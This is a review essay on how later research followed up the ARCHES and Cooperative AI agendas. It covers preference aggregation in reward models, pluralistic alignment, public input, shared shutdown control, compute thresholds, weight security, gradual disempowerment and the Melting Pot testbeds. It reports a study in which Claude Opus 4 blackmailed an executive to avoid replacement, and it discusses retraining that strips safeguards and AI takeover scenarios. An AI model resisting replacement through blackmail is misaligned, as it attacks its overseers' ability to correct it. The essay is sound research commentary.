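Ordinary preference training assumes that one set of scores explains all the raters' comparisons, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this training learns when raters want different things and the data do not record who they are. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an answer one point for every alternative they rank below it.

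Suppose that raters rank three answers as follows.

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

For every 100 raters, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, and C gets 40 × 1 = 40. B wins, although 60 percent of the raters prefer A to B.

Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B 70 percent and C 20 percent. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so B must get the highest score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking the players in a tournament.

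Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. No rater ranks B last, but 40 percent rank A last. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that these answers tend to be bland.

The influence of C is harder to defend. If A and B were the only answers, A would win by 60 to 40, but adding C makes B the winner. Both groups rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the result can depend on how many paraphrases the data contains. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity.

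Developers also change the voting rule, perhaps without meaning to, when they reduce several raters' judgments of a pair to a majority verdict before training. Many do this to remove noise. In the example, this makes A the winner because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Ranking answers by how many majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

Real reward models also depart from the Borda result because they must score answers that were not in their training data, so changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

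The Borda count can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the welfare of each of these users by 1 unit and raises the welfare of each of the others, who make up a fifth of the users, by 20 units. Mentioning the grants then raises average welfare by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But if raters choose the answer they like better, 80 percent will choose the one that omits the grants, and the chatbot will learn to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving stronger preferences more weight would give the most power to people with the most extreme preferences.

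Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent in the example falsely rank C above B, A gets 120 points, C gets 100 and B only 80, so their favourite wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their ranking only matters if they are picked, and then the rule follows it. But the rule ignores everyone else's ranking, which makes it an odd way to serve a whole population.

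Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting disagreement before deciding how to handle it. Their method estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm, without telling the model which were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. However, the hidden disagreement in this test was between two sets of instructions, and using the low end of the range is not obviously the right response when two groups of people disagree.

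### How much welfare gets lost

Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half of what was possible.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this measure to preference training. In their model, each user values every answer at some number u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

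(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.53 when β is 5. In the second case, even the best method may deliver only 40 percent of the achievable welfare. More reliable choices make the problem worse because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is, whereas someone who hesitates between two answers probably values them about equally.

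A method called Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit. It uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the example with three answers, it always gives A. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would vary its answer. Gölz and colleagues found that ordinary preference training could do far worse. Developers usually restrict how far training may move a model from its starting point, and under this restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

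That finding now looks less damaging to the standard method. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model would give before preference training. If the two match, ordinary preference training is within a constant factor of the best possible result, which is a practical reason to collect comparisons of the model's own answers. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, so the second is more a refinement of the first than a rebuttal from a rival group.

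Asking each person for more than one comparison would also help. With only one, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as a population split into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to reveal the mixture of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure.

Average welfare can be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method with a distortion guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method uses information about users, such as their settings and saved memories, to give different groups different answers. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, which means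 it got roughly 93 percent of the welfare it could have had from the best choice made for it alone. Under Nash learning, the figures were 1.28 and roughly 78 percent.

Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup makes no difference to anyone else's. Much of what people ask chatbots for is similar, so tailoring answers to each person can remove the need for a compromise. But the committee that ARCHES describes has one electricity grid, so its members must all live with the same decision.

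### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of opinions a society considers acceptable.) A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in some population.

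For example, suppose someone asks whether eating meat is wrong. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the main positions, and a steerable model can answer as a Buddhist or a cattle farmer would. If 30 percent of a country's people think it is wrong, a distributional model answers yes 30 percent of the time. This would be useful for simulating a survey, but a randomly chosen answer would be strange to someone asking for advice.

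Each kind also requires someone to make a decision. The developer of an Overton-pluralistic model has to decide which opinions are reasonable, and someone has to choose the population a distributional model should match. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, should guide such decisions, including whose feedback developers collect, what they ask and how they combine the replies.

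Later researchers turned these definitions into training methods. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a main model with models of particular communities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) extends steerability from individuals to organisations with their own rules for making decisions. In one field, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding, so checking the final answers may not reveal whose values a model is applying.

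Direction 24 is graded "sustained" for research on conflicting preferences. The grade does not imply that ARCHES inspired this research, which draws mainly on voting theory and experience with preference training. Critch and Krueger also wanted plans for people with conflicting beliefs. Suppose two owners of a farm disagree about whether the summer will be dry. Both may accept a plan that gives more say next year to whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to be right. Research on pluralistic alignment has produced much less on bargains of this kind.

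### Asking the public

Some researchers have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across the groups into a list of principles and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

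Seeking broad support makes it easier to write a list of principles, but it leaves out the questions where people most need a way to settle their differences. This research also had only a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company drew on it to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

For *Collective Alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to sensitive questions, then compared their views with its existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and postponed or rejected others.

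The results of such exercises depend on whom the researchers ask. To make this easier to study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. It links each person's ratings to their background and stated preferences. Ordinary preference training discards this information when it pools everyone's comparisons.

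Even a representative sample may not have settled opinions to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since people who find a question difficult may be inconsistent for good reasons. But it is a reason to let people think about and discuss a question before collecting their answers.

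Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about the conditions for reasonable public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Science, 2024). Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined these predictions to select the best drafts. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

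The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the discussion. The mediators were other participants, so the experiments did not test the system against professionals. Successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as to the majority's.

This is close to what Critch and Krueger asked for in Direction 22, because the system predicts how the members of a group will react to a proposal. But the participants were strangers with equal votes and no organization to run. A real committee has a chair, factions and members who might walk out, and Critch and Krueger wanted the system to take these into account.

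Direction 23 was about settling questions of fact. Critch and Krueger hoped that two rival laboratories might agree in advance which of them would win a race, and then join forces. They cited a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. The Habermas Machine instead looks for a statement the group will endorse, which can be false. Critch and Krueger had warned that a service that pushed too hard for agreement could produce groupthink. Both directions count as reframed, because the work moved from overseers who must make a decision to citizens discussing an issue.

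### Who can stop the system?

One objection to all these exercises is that the company does not share control over the AI system. It chooses the questions and the participants, then decides what to do with the answers. OpenAI could reject proposals that its participants supported, and they could not overrule it.

Defenders of public input can reply that millions of users could never operate a system together, but that their opinions can still affect its rules, just as citizens influence the rules for the electricity grid without running it. A company that publishes its rules and the survey results also makes it easier for outsiders to see where it has ignored the public. This research would also be useful to people who want to share control, since they will need some method of combining their opinions.

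This is a good defence of asking the public, but it doesn't answer the objection. The public has influence only as long as the company wants it to. Critch and Krueger proposed Direction 25 because rival institutions may not trust each other's goodwill. In their example, the Alpha Institute lets the Beta Institute control part of how it uses a dangerous technology, and gets similar control over Beta in return. A company could do something similar by giving an outside body the final say on changes to its rules. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did this in the experiments described here.

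Some of the technology for shared control already existed in 2020. A program can require passwords from several people before it runs, and cryptographic methods let several parties carry out a computation together without revealing their data to one another. Deciding how many parties must agree to a shutdown is harder. Critch and Krueger mention requiring a unanimous vote or letting any member stop the system alone, but they don't choose between the two.

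Suppose ten overseers vote on whether to shut down an AI system. Each has an 80 percent chance of voting for a shutdown in a real emergency and a 5 percent chance of doing so when nothing is wrong.

| Votes needed | Chance of shutdown in an emergency | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One | Almost 100% | 40% |
| Six | 97% | Almost zero |
| Ten | 11% | Almost zero |

Requiring six votes is far better than either extreme if the overseers make their mistakes independently, as the calculation assumes. But if they all rely on the same report, perhaps one written by the AI system itself, they will tend to be wrong together, and most of the advantage disappears.

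Direction 25 is graded "little followed". A leading AI system that rival institutions can run only by agreement is still a proposal, although cryptographers have continued to improve the components it would need. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

Direction 21 gets the same grade, although the danger behind it has become easier to demonstrate. Critch and Krueger worried that a committee member who suspected a fault might not dare to propose a shutdown, in case the others voted it down and the system took precautions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put language models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him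 in 96 percent of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. The experiment does show that a system's access to its overseers' correspondence can matter.

The obvious precaution is to keep the committee's private discussions off any computer the system can read. As a second safeguard, Critch and Krueger suggested training the system to behave as if it had not seen these discussions even when it has. They compared this to methods that stop an algorithm from using a person's race or sex in its decisions. They also warned that if the system never reacts to leaked information, the committee may not notice the leak, and someone who later disables the safeguard will find that the system already has a great deal of private information.

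## What came of the directions for many humans and many AI systems?

The last four directions in ARCHES concern several people or institutions that each rely on their own AI systems. Most of the later work on oversight, norms and security grew out of law, moral philosophy and computer security. The fear that people will have no place among AI systems can be traced more clearly to ARCHES, because Critch and Krueger both kept writing about it.

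### When outsiders should inspect a developer

Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, concerns the resources a group would need to build a prepotent AI system, one whose effects on the world nobody could stop or reverse. Knowing this would help decide when outsiders should inspect a private developer's work. Critch and Krueger wanted to sort computing activities into those that are obviously safe, those that need precautions by the developer, those that need an outside regulator, and those that should be banned. They compared this to American farming rules, many of which apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage.

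Critch and Krueger suggested starting with games, by measuring how much extra speed or memory lets one program dominate another, since researchers can't study prepotence by building many prepotent systems. The eventual aim was to predict the winner from theory, without running the contest.

Lawmakers passed AI laws without the theory. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

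A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

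These thresholds are measurable, as Critch and Krueger wanted, but they are only loosely related to danger. Better training methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it. A developer can also get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute. Revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of what its models can do.

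Critch and Krueger also warned that a published limit would work like a speed limit on a highway, with many developers staying just under it. Counting the models slightly below and slightly above each limit would test this, but many developers don't publish their training compute. Their incentives suggest that the warning is right about only some of them. A company that wants the best model on the market can't stay under 10²⁶ operations for long, and it is unlikely to turn customers away to keep its revenue under $500 million. But the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would reach the European limit at about 24 trillion tokens, and might well stop at 23 trillion. Clustering just below the limits is therefore most likely among smaller developers, whom Critch and Krueger had less reason to worry about than larger ones.

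Lawmakers have taken up the idea behind Direction 26, probably without any influence from ARCHES. They favor training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it in advance, but nobody has shown that a particular amount makes prepotence possible.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

In the example behind Direction 27, social contract learning, Alice and Bob work for different companies and go on a date. Alice offers to let Bob sell her employer goods at an exorbitant price. Bob's company would profit, and neither of them has read the relevant law, but Bob refuses because he doesn't want to help Alice betray her employer. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems to learn this kind of restraint towards businesses, states and civilisation as a whole. They reasoned that human extinction would be an extreme disruption of social order, so systems that avoid smaller disruptions might avoid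 that one too. This reasoning is stronger for sudden catastrophes than for slow change in which nobody breaks a rule.

They expected self-driving cars to be the testing ground, because each car has to satisfy its own passenger while respecting others on the road, and the cars together have to avoid causing traffic jams.

With language models, the question shifted from driving to conversation. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) starts from the fact that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. Likewise, a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service agent. The theory explains such standards as conventions that change over time and that people maintain by approving and disapproving of one another's conduct. On this view, an AI system would have to learn the norms of each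 setting, because no single list of human values covers them all.

Contractualists in moral philosophy ask which principles the affected people could reasonably accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) takes a related view. It argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate them. The principles people could reasonably accept can differ from the conventions they live under. For example, a custom that keeps some people out of good jobs may be a stable convention, but the people it excludes have good reason to reject it. An AI system that learns only which behaviour people approve of would learn that custom too.

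Direction 27 counts as reframed. Both lines of work draw on much older ideas in social science and philosophy and would probably exist without ARCHES.

### Systems that others can alter

Direction 28, reimplementation security, aims to stop one party from altering an AI system in a way that endangers everyone else. Critch and Krueger compared this to preventing an outsider from using a drug to corrupt an employee who can make large payments from his company's account. They proposed disguising the code of publicly available systems that could become dangerous if modified or scaled up. Engineers working on the most powerful systems would not be able to read all the source code, and somebody would monitor access to hardware that could be used to reverse-engineer it.

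The main thing to protect is now a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some companies publish them, which lets anyone retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported progress in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, but Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that defences of this kind could fail after small changes to the test. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success by leaving dangerous material out of the training text, though their models could still use such material if somebody supplied it later.

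Companies that keep their model weights private have to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states.

This direction has also been reframed, from hiding code to guarding weights and making safeguards durable. Security researchers had their own reasons to do this work, since they wanted to prevent theft and misuse. Critch and Krueger's warning about side effects still applies, because a system that outsiders can't alter may also be hard for its owners to repair.

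### A place for people

Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria, concerns whether people can keep a stable role among machines. In Critch and Krueger's example, Alice, here a small business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms to raise their pages in search rankings. Alice hires one too, first to design the layout, later to choose the headlines as well, and finally to write the posts. Each decision is sensible, but by the end the firm has replaced her as the blog's author.

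Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a machine might permanently displace a person. The person may be too slow or make worse decisions. The third, less obvious reason is that a computer can produce a record of its internal processes and a person can't, so others may prefer to deal with the machine when trust matters.

They suggested studying this with program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program and has no reason to replace it after seeing the other's. Suppose P is a program that models a human H, and Q is an AI system. H has a stable place beside Q if P and Q are in program equilibrium and P's behaviour against Q predicts H's very accurately. This is easy to arrange if the game rewards only players who prove they are human. Whether people would be irreplaceable in any other sort of game is an open question. Even a positive answer would be only as reliable as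 the model of the human, and Q would have to rely on that model too.

Critch soon turned from equilibria to stories. In November 2020, Critch published a post on which areas of AI research matter for existential safety. It promoted work on applications with many stakeholders but had no concrete extinction scenarios. He provided some in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors instead of one.)

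Critch's story of the "production web" describes how the self-sufficient economy of automated companies imagined in ARCHES could come about. Companies buy software to advise their managers, then find it can do the managers' jobs. Those that hold back lose business. The last workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The machines gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

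Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead, the group still gets there, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web if a competitor took its place. Critch proposes making the competition less intense as well as improving each system.

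The story doesn't explain why an AI that serves its company's shareholders would let them run out of air. If the AI doesn't serve them, the problem seems to be ordinary misalignment. A defender can answer that the boards of directors are in a social dilemma. Suppose every board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is still doing what the board wants, and that these meetings slow the company down. A board that cancels its meetings gets ahead of its rivals. If all the boards cancel, none gets ahead and they all lose some control, even though every AI followed its instructions.

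That explains how people could lose control without being disobeyed, but not why the boards or a regulator would fail to bring the meetings back once the damage became visible. Keeping people alive would cost a hugely productive economy very little. The story therefore works only if competition is so close that even small costs matter, or if the danger becomes clear too late for anyone to intervene.

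### From the production web to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the worry from companies to culture and the state. Krueger is one of its six authors. The paper cites ARCHES only for its general advice to consider the side effects of many interacting systems, and names a later taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell as a closer match. It carries over the fear behind Direction 29 from the work of 2020 and 2021, but contains no theory of human-compatible equilibria.

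Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that people's deliberate influence would weaken too. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

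A remedy in one area may cause problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they lose political leverage because they now depend on the government for income and it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute form, people cannot afford land, energy or other necessities because machines make more profitable use of them. The researchers propose measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, along with limits on what AI systems may own. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't, and they concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible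 plan.

Critch is even more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is a personal judgement, and their paper includes no calculation to support it.

### Would everyone lose power?

The most damaging objection is that people who own shares and land will still have an income when wages disappear. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The result might be terrible inequality, but a few people would still be in charge. The essay also argues that it is doubtful the leaders of a few states and companies would lose power by competing with each other while truthful AI advisers were warning them. Its rough estimate is that disempowerment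 of all humans with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has compared capital owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison shows that a group can own nearly everything at the start and still lose its position. But the aristocrats lost theirs to other people and did not starve, so the comparison is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

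Part of this dispute comes from the word "alignment". Kulveit and colleagues use it for how well a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to economies and states as well as machines. An AI system may do exactly what a company asks while the company does less and less for the public. Someone who counts a system as aligned only if it protects humanity's interests will say that this scenario involves misalignment. The two sides can agree about what would happen but disagree about whether the usual alignment research would prevent it.

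The essay's attempt to strengthen the scenario assumes that AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Many companies compete to sell it, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version explains why people might ignore the warnings, but according to the essay, this partial alignment probably would not last, since millions of AI systems would be working to improve it.

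The essay also raises the question of whether handing decisions to AI would be bad if the AI made better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as existential only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. More automation alone does not meet this test, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the authority back. The test seems right, but it may be hard to apply in time, since a power that nobody has used for years may turn out not to work.

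Other critics rely on politics to counter disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the worry that such corporations would speed up disempowerment. It suggests redistribution for people who lose their jobs and political remedies for other losses of power, because humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the right to vote may lose its force once governments can do without their citizens.

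Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would hold the process back, such as organised opposition or a change in public attitudes. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. His objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it, because opposition can fail, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss how automated policing could suppress protest.

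*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions the assumption that today's institutions are aligned well enough to correct themselves. A society whose ability to sort truth from falsehood has already declined might not recognise the problem or be able to coordinate a response. This also counts against the suggestion in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people can wait for the problems to emerge before dealing with them.

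The decline could begin while people still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If those teams win business but produce work that reflects human values less well, those values may erode even while a person still approves everything. Alice was in a similar position when she had handed over the headlines but still wrote the posts.

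Direction 29 counts as reframed. Researchers took up the fear that people would be displaced and applied it to whole societies, but they have not identified the economic roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a human.

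## What happened to the reinforcement-learning testbeds for cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues wrote the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda, and most of them worked on reinforcement learning, in which agents can only learn what their environment rewards. They therefore asked for environments where agents need cooperative skills to succeed and can learn them, and where researchers can measure whether they have. Researchers already had several candidates.

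Two of the testbeds were games of pure common interest. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a score and may give only a few hints, so a good hint has to convey more than its literal meaning. In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game in 2019, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points together for every soup they serve. An agent that has only played with copies of itself often develops habits that a new partner can't follow. Nobody in either game gains by cheating a partner, so the games can't be used to test trust between players with conflicting interests.

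Sequential social dilemmas are social dilemmas in which cooperating or defecting is a way of behaving over hundreds of moves rather than a single choice. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in any patch that the players have stripped bare.

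### A test with strangers

DeepMind brought games of all these kinds together in Melting Pot. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) objected in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that researchers usually judged a group of agents by how well it did in training, when the agents might merely have adapted to one another. A maker of self-driving cars needs a broader test, because its cars will meet human drivers and other companies' cars, and it doesn't know in advance whether its own will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

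The test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in one of the games. They may train them for as long as they like and by any method.
2. Melting Pot's designers separately train other agents, the background population, to behave in particular ways. One of these agents cleans the river only when others are cleaning it. The focal agents never meet them in training.
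3. The two groups play together, and the focal agents can't learn any further. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. If there are m of them and they earn R₁, …, Rₘ, it is (R₁ + … + Rₘ)/m.

Researchers then usually rescale the score so that 0 is roughly what an agent gets by moving at random, and 1 is what an agent gets after training directly on the test.

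One of the games, Allelopathic Harvest, is played on a field of 348 berry plants, a third in each of three colours. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour. Berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour, and if the whole field is one colour, they ripen three times as fast as in the mixed field. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one test, four visiting agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green. To the visitors, a berry is worth 4/3 points on average in the mixed field and only 1 in an all-green field, but in the green field three times as many berries ripen in the same time. The visitors therefore do better by going along with planting green, even though they prefer red, than by leaving the field mixed.

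The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. In the standard experiments, some agents trained for their own reward and others, called prosocial agents, trained for the average reward of the group. Prosocial agents generally did worse when placed with unfamiliar agents. In some games, all the agents they trained with cooperated, so they learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. To do well in every game, an agent would have to cooperate or hold back depending on its partners.

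*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. Standard learning methods still did little better than chance in several groups of games. In one kitchen scenario, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent cooks. Rescaled scores could also be misleading. In the game Coins, the trained agents scored high only because the random agent did so badly, and none of them had learned to cooperate.

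Melting Pot met much of the 2020 request. It had games in which cooperation mattered and an exact way to measure performance, though it was less clear that existing methods could learn the harder games. Joel Leibo co-wrote both the agenda and the first Melting Pot paper, which cites the agenda when it discusses effects on other players.

### The winner that didn't learn

NeurIPS hosted a contest based on Melting Pot in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people took part. The contest used four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and a game about dividing territory. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier result.

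The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using machine learning to produce its agents' behaviour. The rules included ways to distinguish fellow focal agents from strangers, and the team improved the rules by watching how they performed. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because people could easily understand the games.

A more serious problem with the contest than hand-written rules was that teams with high scores often left the background agents badly off. In one recording of the territory game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the land peacefully. Suppose the land is worth 30 points. If all three players share it equally, each gets 10 and the score is 10. If the two focal agents remove the third, they get 15 each and the score rises to 15, although the total is still 30. Their cooperation raises the score only at the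 outsider's expense, which is a small version of the collusion that both 2020 agendas warned about.

The organisers had tried to choose scenarios in which an agent could do well while helping everyone, but an agent could still do even better by helping only its own group. They concluded that future contests should also measure the welfare of the background agents, and should rank teams game by game so that nobody could win by excelling at just a few.

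Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the results with a statistical model that estimated each entry's social abilities from the demands of each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score well where a scenario didn't call for these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators. The contest's scores were therefore precise but only partly measured cooperation. The ability estimates depend on the labels people gave the scenarios, but they agree with the recordings.

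### A language model as game master

The organisers had already decided to use language models in the next contest. They based it on Concordia, which Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind had released in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page compares Concordia's worlds to tabletop role-playing games. Each player is an agent with a life history and a memory, and a language model acts as game master. The game master describes a situation to the players, who write their intended actions in ordinary language. It then determines what happens and sends each player a description of what that player can observe.

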